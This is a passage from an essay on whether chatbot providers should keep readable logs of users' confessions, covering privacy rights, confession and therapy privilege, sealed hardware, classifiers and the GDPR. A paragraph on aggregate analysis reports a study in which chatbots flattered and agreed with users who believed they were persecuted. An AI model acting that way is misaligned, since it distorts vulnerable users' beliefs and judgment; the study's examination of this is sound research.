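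Marta voluntarily typed her doubts into a company's product. On the narrower reading of the right, she thereby communicated them, and they are protected by the ordinary rights to privacy and free expression, which a state can override for a good enough reason. If the absolute right also covered stored text, no court could order a provider to hand over a murderer's account of the killing.

Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *The Autonomous Mind* (2019) that freedom of thought should extend to outward acts that are arguably part of thinking, such as keeping a diary or searching the internet. Marta's forty minutes fit that description well, since she was working out what she believed by writing it down.

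Even on the wider reading, storing her words does not force her to reveal anything, punish her or change her mind. Human rights treaties also bind states, so they cover a company's log only indirectly, through a state's duty to protect people from one another. The absolute right to freedom of thought is a strong reason to forbid some later uses of the log, but a weaker reason to forbid keeping it. In the Strasbourg case, for example, convicting the man for his questions alone would have come close to punishing a thought.

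### Intellectual privacy

Neil Richards, an American law professor, argues that people need protection from surveillance and interference while they are forming ideas, including when they think, read and talk in confidence with people they trust. He made this argument, which does not depend on treaties, in *Intellectual Privacy*, a 2008 article that he expanded into a book in 2015.

He reasons that a free society needs people who can develop new and unpopular ideas. Such ideas start out half-formed and often embarrassing. People who believe someone is watching will stay with what is safe and conventional, so the ideas will never reach the stage at which free speech could protect them. The damage happens even if the watcher never uses the information.

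This argument holds only if people read, search or confide less when they are being watched. The size of the effect matters too, because a provider might reasonably accept a little awkwardness in exchange for catching a chatbot that encourages suicide. Users' knowledge of the logging also matters, since a log that Marta has never heard of cannot inhibit her.

### Whether records deter people from confiding

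Recent studies of chatbots mostly concern people who already confide in them. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls. For each one, they imagined a new chatbot with only that control and rated how much it would change their willingness to use the chatbot.

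The options to delete a conversation, delete the account or chat anonymously received the highest ratings. Compared with deleting a conversation, the odds of a higher rating were 69% lower for opting out of model training and 75% lower for processing on the user's device. These figures only compare the controls with one another, so they do not show that an opt-out deters people.

On-device processing can prevent the provider from receiving a conversation, yet it came last in the survey. Thirty-three participants were confused about it, including one who thought it meant continuing the chat on another device. A technical guarantee will not make people more candid if they don't understand it. About one participant in six believed that no control would really protect them, and one feared that too much honesty about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". The survey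 left out everyone who avoids confiding in chatbots, the group that records may deter most.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the others as a companion that would. When discussing loneliness, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.98 versus 5.53 on a seven-point scale), though the gap was clear only among those who discussed loneliness on the first day. People rated themselves as equally honest with both versions, and any difference in how much they wrote could have been chance.

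The researchers logged every message from both groups, though they did not read them. The promise to forget was therefore untrue, but it still made people more comfortable. A provider could also make users more comfortable with a reassuring sentence, without changing what it stores.

Some users protect themselves by changing what they type. In 21 American interviews from 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, found that ten people withheld or disguised details. One asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then talked about her own troubles through the character. Most of the ten left out details such as names and dates, and said this made them more comfortable sharing the rest. The other eleven took no precautions, and seven of them said immediate relief mattered more to them than a distant risk.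 Seven of the 21 wrongly believed their chats had the protection of health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American law that binds doctors and insurers.

People confide in chatbots despite the records. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, but this finding does not support the claim that records silence people. Perhaps users would say less if they understood what providers keep. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that, because participants who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. Christakis thinks uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to disclose too much on false assumptions.

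Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, analysed 2,909 Reddit posts and found people who regarded their chats as something like a diary and felt watched. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion. Neither study measured how many people stopped confiding as a result, which is harder to document than worry.

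The best experiment on deterrence concerns internet use in general. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023, each with a short news article on a sensitive subject. Each prompt had a 70% chance of mentioning the tracking of personal data, in both the article and a notification. For instance, one article reported new abortion bans in American states, and the version that mentioned tracking described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject, and most prompts also asked them to look something up or answer a personal question.

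After reading about tracking, people's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching fell by 13%, and the odds that they answered the personal question by 23%. Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the reminders very probably caused the drops. But the reminders were weak, raising people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale where the average was already about 3.7. A stronger reminder, such as a notice that an employee had read their chat, might well have a larger effect. People who happened to receive more reminders over the six weeks were somewhat less comfortable searching, but the other two measures showed no reliable difference.

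Older research recorded what people did after news of real surveillance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks exposed mass monitoring by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", over 32 months. After the leaks, average monthly views fell about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. He had no true control group, since the news could have affected everyone.

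Whether the effect lasted depends on whether the page on Hamas is counted, because its readership surged during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that page, views dropped by just under 25% at once and then kept declining. With it, the initial drop was larger, but views then kept rising as they had before. Fear of looking like a terrorist may also be a poor guide to fear of a reviewer at OpenAI. In Penney's later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, people responding to hypothetical cases said that government surveillance and legal notices addressed to them personally would inhibit them most. If that holds for chatbots, the prospect of police access may deter users more than human review does.

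Other results are mixed. Festic and colleagues list an earlier study that found fewer Google searches for personally sensitive terms after the Snowden leaks, and another in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. Daoust Braun et al. (2026) describe the effects in this field as generally small.

Richards's premise is probably true, then, but most of the measured effects are modest, and none of these studies compared what people confide when a provider can read the chat with what they confide when it can't. With so many users, even a small effect could mean that many people never ask for help. But the case for confidentiality must also rest on what the provider owes Marta, because a provider could prevent deterrence by keeping quiet about its logs. She would then write freely only because she didn't know who might read her messages,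 and most people would think that was worse.

### Confession and therapy

Churches and courts have long protected certain confidences with two kinds of rule: a duty on the listener not to tell, and a legal privilege that keeps some confidential communications out of evidence.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it protects | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal of confession (Catholic canon law) | The priest, and any interpreter or person who overhears | Whatever the penitent confesses | None |
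| Clergy privilege (national or state law) | Courts | Confidential spiritual conversations | Vary; some places exclude child abuse |
| Therapist's duty of confidentiality | The therapist | What the patient says, and the notes | Serious danger, child abuse, some court orders |
| Therapist privilege (US federal courts) | Courts | Conversations during treatment | The patient's waiver; possibly a serious threat |

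A Catholic priest who directly breaks the seal of confession incurs automatic excommunication. Canon law also forbids him to use what he heard against the penitent, even if nobody could trace it back to the confession. If Marta had confessed while she was treasurer, her priest could not have replaced her because of it, even quietly. Because the rule limits use as well as disclosure, it is stricter than the terms of any chatbot provider in the earlier comparison.

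The seal of confession has no exception for child abuse, and several governments have tried to create one. In 2017 an Australian royal commission on child sexual abuse recommended that the law require clergy to report abuse they learn of in confession. The commission had heard of abusers who confessed and went on abusing. Several Australian states have since passed such laws, and Washington State passed a similar one in 2025. Catholic bishops sued over the Washington law, a federal judge blocked it as applied to confession, and the state agreed not to enforce that part.

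Supporters of mandatory reporting say that no ritual should matter more than a child's safety. Opponents reply that priests will go to prison rather than comply, and that abusers who expect a report will stop confessing, so priests would lose any chance to urge them to turn themselves in. The secrecy of confession makes both sides' predictions about what abusers and priests would do very hard to check.

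Therapist privilege in American federal courts dates from *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot a man dead and then seen a clinical social worker for about fifty sessions. His family sued and demanded the notes. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged, reasoning that people will not speak frankly in therapy if they fear exposure in court. It refused to let judges weigh each case afterwards, because patients need to know in advance whether their words are protected. In dissent, Antonin Scalia asked how many people would really avoid therapy because of a possible future lawsuit, and pointed out that no privilege covers what people tell their mothers. The chatbot studies have not yet resolved his question about deterrence.

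Therapists must sometimes break a confidence to protect others. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning them or calling the police. Many other states adopted some version of this duty, while some permit a warning but don't require one.

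In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because those patients stopped talking or therapists stopped treating them. Differences between states can have many causes, and Edwards could not observe what patients told anyone. Still, the estimate gives AI providers reason to doubt that more referrals would make everyone safer.

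### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025 Sam Altman suggested "something like 'AI privilege'", writing that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". He left open who would hold the privilege and what exceptions it would have. OpenAI has an interest in the idea, since a privilege would reassure its customers and could protect it from some demands for their data.

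Others want more limited protections. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that policymakers explore privileges like those for health and legal records. It also calls for strong encryption and suggests automatic deletion, for example after three months. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that users would be "chilled" without privacy protections, though it offers no data. It wants police to get a warrant for chats, and companies to fight bulk demands in court and warn users before handing anything over. It does not ask for a new privilege.

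The most developed legal argument comes from two law professors, Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026). They want courts to start with existing law. Attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with other people, such as an interpreter or an accountant, if the client needs them to get legal help. Conversations with a chatbot that helps someone prepare to meet a lawyer could qualify on the same ground. American judges have disagreed about such claims in *Heppner* and *Warner*. Roth and Wexler add that a federal judge could create a new AI privilege, as the Supreme Court did for therapy in *Jaffee*, but should do so openly and only after considering how far current law reaches.

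Their approach would not help Marta, who wasn't seeking legal advice. They compare a confession typed into a chatbot with one written in a diary. If a client writes "I robbed the bank" in a diary, police who find it while executing a warrant may use it, even if the client has told a lawyer the same thing. Only a new privilege could keep what Marta said about the 900 euros out of evidence on the ground that she was confiding.

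Critics of a new privilege point out that a chatbot takes no vow, holds no licence and answers to no professional body. A priest risks excommunication and a therapist can lose the right to practise, while a provider can rewrite its terms of service. *Jaffee* covered licensed professionals, which gave judges a reasonably clear boundary. An AI privilege could cover almost anything people type, and some might run their plans through a chatbot just to make them privileged. Even Marta's first message would be hard to sort by purpose, and Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Roth and Wexler cite, warns that sorting such varied conversations afterwards could be unworkable.

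Defenders can answer that a privilege exists for the speaker's sake, and that the law protects some confidences between people who have no licence. American courts recognise a privilege for conversations between spouses, which a participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) contrasted with conversations with an AI partner. Lawmakers could also create the missing duty. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued since 2016 that companies which invite people's trust and collect their secrets should owe them duties of care and loyalty, somewhat as doctors and lawyers do. A provider that wanted its users to have a privilege could accept such a duty in return, with penalties for breaking it. Without that duty, a privilege would restrict the courts but leave the company free to read and reuse the conversations.

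A privilege could also protect the provider from scrutiny. A company facing a suit like the Raine family's would benefit from a rule that kept the log out of court. The usual reply is that the privilege should belong to the user, as it does to the patient in therapy. The user, or whoever represents the user's estate, could then waive it, and the company could not invoke it against them.

That works for the Raines but not for the victims' families in Tumbler Ridge, where the user was the killer. If the privilege passed to her estate, the estate could block the families, which would benefit OpenAI. Exceptions could solve part of this problem. Roth and Wexler note that privilege already doesn't apply when someone uses the conversation to further a crime or fraud. A court could also keep the user's messages confidential but examine the provider's safety scores, access logs and decisions, which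 concern the company's conduct. The model's replies are harder to separate because they usually reveal what the user wrote.

On balance, a narrow privilege for people who seek help seems defensible if the user holds it and it comes with a duty on the provider. A general privilege for everything typed into a chatbot would protect too many people who confided nothing and would too often hide the company's mistakes.

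### Religious belief, other secrets and secular doubt

Defenders of special treatment for belief can point to the absolute right in Article 18 and to the history of states imprisoning and killing people for what they believed. In some countries, leaving a religion is still a crime. A record of doubt can also mislead more than a record of illness, because a doubt may pass. Marta may believe again by spring, but a reviewer who reads her log then could still conclude that she doesn't.

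But disclosing other secrets can be just as dangerous. In parts of the United States, a conversation about abortion may now be riskier than one about God. The GDPR does not rank belief above health or sex life. Experiments have not found that people are especially easy to deter from expressing their beliefs. Festic and colleagues included religion among the everyday topics they studied, and no specific topic made a significant difference to the results.

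Giving stronger protection to belief alone would also require providers to use software that identified conversations about religion, and the labels would amount to a list of users' beliefs. A rule that equally protected all conversations in which users confide would need less sorting, and would cover Marta's insomnia and guilt along with her loss of faith.

Secular moral doubt has a good claim to the same protection. The UN Human Rights Committee says that Article 18 protects atheistic and non-theistic beliefs, and the European Court of Human Rights has called Article 9 a precious asset for atheists, agnostics and the unconcerned. But European judges usually require a belief to have some cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance before Article 9 protects it. Doubt is often incoherent, and someone struggling with whether to report a colleague may hold no system of belief. The threshold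 makes sense when a person claims an exemption from a rule because of a conviction, but much less sense for private thought, since Article 9 covers thought and conscience as well as religion and Marta is not asking to be excused from anything.

Older confidentiality rules protect religious people far better than nonreligious people. Suppose an atheist took 900 euros from a chess club, feels the same remorse as Marta and tells a wise old friend. The friend is not bound by the seal of confession, and in most places a court could make the friend testify. Lawmakers who extended only clergy privilege to chatbots would preserve that inequality and force judges to decide whether a person's guilt was religious enough to qualify for protection.

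## The case for oversight without readable records

Marta cannot check whether a provider keeps its promise of discreet reviewers or prompt deletion. Some cryptographers, security engineers and privacy lawyers think better design could settle most of the dispute. They want chatbots to respond to danger, and companies to learn from their mistakes, without anyone keeping text that a person could read. Christakis describes this as a move from "promise-based" to "constraint-based" privacy.

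A provider can oversee conversations without keeping readable records by combining three designs. Protected hardware hides each conversation from the provider while the model processes it. Automatic screening responds to danger during the conversation and leaves no readable record. Aggregate analysis reports patterns across many conversations without displaying any of them.

### Hardware that the provider cannot look into

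When two people message each other on WhatsApp, only their phones hold the keys that decrypt the text. But large chatbot models need more computing power than a phone has, so a computer in the provider's data centre must decrypt the user's message. A trusted execution environment is a closed-off part of such a computer. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and blocks access by the machine's operating system and administrators.

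Apple introduced this kind of processing for its AI features in 2024, and Meta began using it in 2025 for features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages. On 13 May 2026, Meta extended it to whole conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, in a mode called Incognito Chat, announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). Until then, Meta had received everything people typed to Meta AI in WhatsApp in readable form.

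The protection depends on a check that the user's phone makes before it sends anything. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes the process:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the request. Meta's gateway can see that a request has arrived but not the address.
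3. The phone sends a random number. The protected server returns a report containing that number, an encryption key and a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The server's AMD processor signs the report with a key unique to the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature, the random number (which stops an attacker from reusing an old report) and the age of the processor's own software. It also checks that the software's fingerprint carries a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps a public log of approved versions. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
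5. The phone encrypts the message so that only the protected server can open it. The model writes a reply, and the server encrypts it and keeps no copy. Because the server remembers nothing, the phone sends the whole conversation again with each new message.

These checks show that the server is running the software Meta logged, but outsiders have to examine that software to find out whether it is harmless. Meta says it will let eligible researchers inspect the programs, though it keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. A researcher could look for code that copies Marta's messages elsewhere, but could not read the instructions that shape the chatbot's reply when she mentions suicide.

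### What Meta still records, and what reviewers found

Suppose Marta had used Incognito Chat that night. By Meta's account, nobody at the company could have read about her lost faith, the 900 euros or her thoughts of suicide, and Meta would not have saved the conversation. The session would have ended when she left the app or locked her phone, so she would have had nothing to delete eleven days later.

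Some traces would remain. Meta would know that her account had used the feature, according to WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. The protected servers also send out technical counters, such as how busy they are, and the types of log messages that Meta has approved as free of user data. For some features, the phone connects directly to Meta after the first contact, which may reveal the phone's internet address. The white paper does not specify whether Incognito Chat is one of these features.

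Web search is a larger gap. It is on by default, and when the model needs current information, it sends Meta a readable query of up to 100 characters, which Meta passes to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity and instructs the model to include as little as possible. But if Marta asked what happens to people who steal from a church, even a short query naming her parish could reveal a good deal. She can turn search off beforehand or see the queries afterwards.

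Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe, that the security company found in WhatsApp's system before launch. One severe fault was that the server loaded some settings after it had computed its fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have approved the server. Another severe fault would have let someone who had broken into a server once impersonate it indefinitely by reusing its report. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed with an explanation.

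NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a separate review of the message summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the review took 115 person-days and confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no messages. The review also found a remaining weakness, which is that users are anonymous only as long as Meta and the relay company don't combine what they know.

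Both reviews predate Incognito Chat, and Meta updates part of the protected software every week, so anyone who wants to know what is running now depends on the public log. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of that log in May and found that 30 were still at their starting entry and ten had never been set up. Outsiders cannot use an empty log to catch a secret change to the software, though this doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's conversation.

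Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who advised Meta on the system, told WIRED he was confident that it "will do the job". He has also warned that any such service becomes a very valuable target. On this evidence, the protection is real and much stronger than a privacy policy. Marta would no longer have to trust everyone with access to a database of conversations, though she would still have to trust the chip makers, the relay company and the experts who look for faults. She would also depend on Meta to keep offering the mode. Five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages, citing low use.

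### Screening during the conversation

A chatbot running on protected hardware can still react to danger. A safety classifier inside the hardware can score each message, taking into account everything that came before it. If the score passes a threshold, the software can show a helpline, steer the model towards a more careful reply or refuse the request. The text and the score disappear when the session ends.

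Christakis and Swire explain that, broadly, the WhatsApp mode keeps both the model's own refusals and the verdicts of separate classifiers inside the protected server, and that someone who keeps trying to get round the safeguards can be temporarily blocked without any employee seeing why. Meta chooses the thresholds but can't see when a conversation crosses them. It also conceals how much data passes to the classifiers, because the amount could help someone infer the result.

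A provider can also screen conversations on ordinary servers and then delete the text. For example, Anthropic doesn't need a stored transcript to show Claude users a crisis banner. But without protected hardware, users have to trust the provider to delete the text.

Screening could still give Marta nearly all the immediate help she received in the original story. Since her phone resends the conversation with each message, the classifier could also connect signs scattered over her forty minutes of writing. Peart and colleagues found that most of the models they tested missed such signs, so a provider would still have to choose or train one that detects them. No classifier could connect that night with another a week later, because each session starts without any record of earlier ones, so screening is poorly suited to delusions that grow over several weeks.

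A provider can learn a little by counting how often its software shows a helpline. It can spot a sudden rise and file the annual figures that California will require from operators of companion chatbots, without keeping any conversation text. But a count can't show whether the helpline was warranted, which Grow Therapy's reviewers could judge only by reading conversations. A provider that keeps no conversations would have to look for false alarms with scripted users, or with volunteers who agree to let staff read what they write.

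### Aggregate analysis

In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, the best-known system for finding patterns in conversations without people reading them one by one. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model gives each group a title and a summary. The system drops groups with too few users, and a further automated check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts then see a map of topics. Marta's conversation might become one of several thousand under "religious doubt and family expectations", with no mention of the parish or the 900 euros.

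In its first large study, Anthropic ran Clio on a million Claude conversations. It also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless subjects, such as combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A provider could use the same comparison to find out whether its classifier repeatedly and wrongly flags expressions of penitence as dangerous.

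Later work examined subtler harms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used privacy-preserving methods to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some recurring patterns, the chatbot flattered and agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them, or firmly passed moral judgment on people it knew only from the user's account. This suggests that a company can learn a lot about this kind of fault without employees reading users' confessions.

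However, Clio starts with readable conversations. Somebody has to hold the text until the program has processed it, so aggregate analysis reduces human reading but does not eliminate the record. Anthropic has also used Clio to remove a network of accounts that generated spam, which required tracing a pattern back to those accounts. Christakis describes a related Anthropic technique, hierarchical summarisation, which condenses separate exchanges into a summary of each account to detect, for instance, automated influence campaigns. A summary of Marta's account would be shorter than her conversation log but could be just as revealing.

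Researchers at Google have worked on both weaknesses. *Urania* (2025), by Daogao Liu and colleagues, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds random noise to the results, so that any given result is at most *e*^ε times as likely with one person's data as without it. The designers choose ε, and smaller values protect people better. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. For a count that includes each person once, this typically takes noise of one or two, which would barely change a total of 20,000 but would make a total of two meaningless. In October 2025 Google also described a system that sorts transcripts from its Recorder app inside protected hardware and releases only noisy totals.

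Combining the two would let a provider find patterns in conversations it could not read. Nothing in Meta's white paper suggests that the company does this for Incognito Chat. Even if it did, the rule that protects Marta would also hide rare harms. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to three people who felt guilty about a theft, the system would discard the group for being too small.

### Sealed mode

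Christakis proposed his sealed mode two months before the WhatsApp launch. It would exclude conversations from training, advertising and routine human review, delete them quickly, confine any personal profile to the mode, and encrypt everything. By Christakis and Swire's analysis, the WhatsApp mode meets or exceeds all of these conditions. It is stricter about profiles because it keeps no memory.

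Unlike the WhatsApp mode, Christakis's original version allows brief storage for security. It also allows staff to open a conversation in rare cases, when an automatic check finds a severe danger, with an auditable record of the access. When he and Swire summarised the proposal in May, they described human review as an exception that requires the user's consent. That exception could help Marta if she wanted a person to read her message, but it would be useless against someone planning a murder.

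Christakis would begin with a labelled "Health & Wellbeing" section that redirects unrelated requests, so that people can't use it to hide abuse. This would suit a conversation about Marta's insomnia and suicidal thoughts, but the software might well redirect her as soon as she mentioned the parish accounts. She wrote about all of it in one message because it was all one problem. Christakis says the same reasoning could extend to legal and crisis conversations, and a section for matters of conscience would be a sensible addition.

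The designs preserve different parts of the four uses of a conversation log:

| Design | Immediate help | Finding patterns | Reconstructing an incident | Holding the provider to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp mode | Inside the chat | Technical counters and tests | Only if the user kept a copy | Can show which software ran, if the public log works |
| Screening with no text kept | Inside the chat | Totals of alarms, but not their accuracy | No | Totals and tests |
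| Aggregate analysis | No | Yes, for common patterns | No, unless the source text survives | Trends, if the provider publishes them |
| Christakis's sealed mode | Inside the chat, with rare escalation | Very limited | For a short time | Access logs and independent audits |

### What the provider can no longer do

Christakis himself states the main objection, which is that a provider can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation. Nobody at Meta could make a referral like the one that led to Darren Zhou's arrest, because no reviewer would see the plan. Nobody could investigate afterwards either. If Adam Raine had used a mode like Incognito Chat, his parents would probably have found no conversations on his phone, and the company would have had no text or safety scores to hand over.

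Encrypted messages between people raise similar problems, but Christakis and Swire point out that in Incognito Chat, Meta's own product writes the replies, and Meta can't inspect those replies.

Christakis and Swire also identify an incentive for companies to avoid reading conversations. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, so a provider that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, while one that cannot read conversations has much less to disclose. A company might therefore adopt a sealed design as much to limit its liability as to protect Marta. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known about the danger, and Christakis and Swire expect scrutiny to move to the design stage, when the company trains the model and sets the thresholds. The public log has a section for those thresholds, which in principle could show when Meta changed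 them. But Meta keeps the model and its instructions private, so outside experts would have to judge the design mostly by testing how the model behaves.

Defenders of sealed designs reply that the chatbot can offer help inside the conversation. This is a good answer for suicide, because providers mostly respond within the conversation anyway. Marta would lose little unless a company began offering to connect her with a trained person. The answer is much weaker for violence, because a refusal or a helpline may slow down a man planning to kill his former girlfriend but doesn't warn her.

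Users can also choose to report an exchange, which sends that part of the conversation to Meta in readable form. These reports could give the company useful examples of bad replies, but they will miss users who don't recognise the harm. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain, and *Who's in Charge?* found that users tended to give higher ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgment. People planning an attack won't report themselves, and users who have died can't report what happened. Meta may also be limited in how it can act on the reports it does receive. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a lawsuit in which an attorney general alleged that WhatsApp's encryption limited Meta's ability to act on reports about messages between people.

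An engineer could add an exception that makes the protected server release a conversation whenever a classifier detects a planned attack. Outsiders could inspect the code for the exception to see how narrow it is. But with the invented error rates used earlier, false alarms would lead the server to release about a thousand harmless conversations for every ten real threats, all from people who chose the mode because they were promised that nobody would read their conversations.

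Saving a copy on the user's own phone is a more promising way to recover some of what is lost. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told WIRED that the company may develop an option to keep some conversations. Meta already lets users record and export reports of some requests to its protected servers, such as requests for message summaries. The reports include evidence of which software handled the requests. They are off by default, and the white paper does not mention Incognito Chat among the requests they cover. They also contain no signature on the text, so a family could show a court which version of the software ran but might still have to prove that nobody had altered the words.

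## Whether data protection law permits safety logs of belief and mental health

Few chatbot conversations run inside sealed hardware, so the provider can usually read the text it stores. If the user is in the European Union, the GDPR governs that storage even when the company is American. A lawyer would ask, in order, whether the text is personal data, whether it reveals a specially protected matter, whether the provider has a lawful basis under Article 6, whether an exception in Article 9(2) applies, and how long the provider may keep the text under Article 5(1)(e). For Marta's conversation, the question about exceptions is the hardest.

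### Personal data and responsibility for it

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person. Marta's log qualifies because it is linked to her account, and a copy without her name may also qualify if the mentions of her parish and old office still identify her. The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal reasons, which covers Marta when she writes about her priest but not the company that stores what she wrote.

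The duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. In 2018 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied this idea to conversations about religion in the *Jehovah's Witnesses* case (C-25/17), under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland preached door to door and took notes for later visits, recording names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances without telling the residents. The Court held that data protection law could cover such notes if the preachers had arranged them so that information about a particular person was easy to find later. It also held the religious community jointly responsible with the preachers, even if it never saw the notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

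A provider's database is far easier to search than a preacher's notebook. The ruling on responsibility also matters for sealed designs. Meta can't read an Incognito Chat, but it decides what the protected servers do with the words, so it probably remains a controller with a controller's duties, though sealing the conversation makes those duties easier to meet.

### Faith, health and the 900 euros

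Article 9(1) prohibits companies from processing special-category data unless an exception applies, and storing data counts as processing it. One could argue either way about whether a doubt alone is a "belief", but Marta also wrote that she goes to Mass every Sunday, which by itself reveals her religion.

Her insomnia and suicidal thoughts clearly concern health. The Court has read "health" broadly since *Lindqvist* (2003). In that case, a Swedish parish volunteer put up a web page about her colleagues. She wrote that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time, and the Court held that this was health data.

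It is less clear whether the GDPR restricts logging Marta's admission of theft. Under Article 10, a company may process data relating to criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court held that this includes information about an investigation or trial, even if no conviction follows. Marta's theft has led to neither. Read broadly, Article 10 covers her admission because it relates to an offence. A narrower reading requires some link to criminal proceedings. Britain settled the point in its Data Protection Act 2018, which includes the alleged commission of offences, but the GDPR has no such provision.

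If Article 10 applied, even Marta's explicit consent would not by itself let the provider keep the confession, because Article 10 has no list of exceptions like the one in Article 9(2). If it doesn't apply, what she wrote about the 900 euros is ordinary personal data, with no more special protection than her phone number. Remorse over something lawful, such as neglecting a dying parent, has no special protection unless the way she writes about it also reveals her faith or her health. Yet it may be the part of the conversation that she would least like anyone to read.

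### How far inference counts

Many users reveal an illness or a religion without stating it. Three rulings of the Court of Justice explain when that is enough.

*OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. The authorities published parts of such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name, though names aren't on the list in Article 9. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a protected matter indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

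*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned data about people's visits to other companies' websites and apps, which Meta linked to their Facebook accounts. The Court held that the prohibition covers such data if they reveal a protected matter, even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

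In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines, which a German pharmacist sold through Amazon, were health data. A customer might have been buying for a relative, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer.

Regulators have applied similar reasoning to advertising. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, 65 million kroner for sharing data with advertisers. It treated the mere fact that someone used the app as special-category data. In 2026 it fined Xandr, an advertising company the Norwegian Consumer Council had named in the same round of complaints.

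These rulings also apply to records the provider generates about Marta, not just the text she typed. A memory entry such as "User is questioning her faith" counts as revealing her belief even if the model misunderstood her. A high score from a suicide classifier is very probably health data if the provider stores it with her account, even though the classifier also flags novelists writing about suicide. After *Lindenapotheke*, a provider can hardly avoid that classification by arguing that the score is only a probability.

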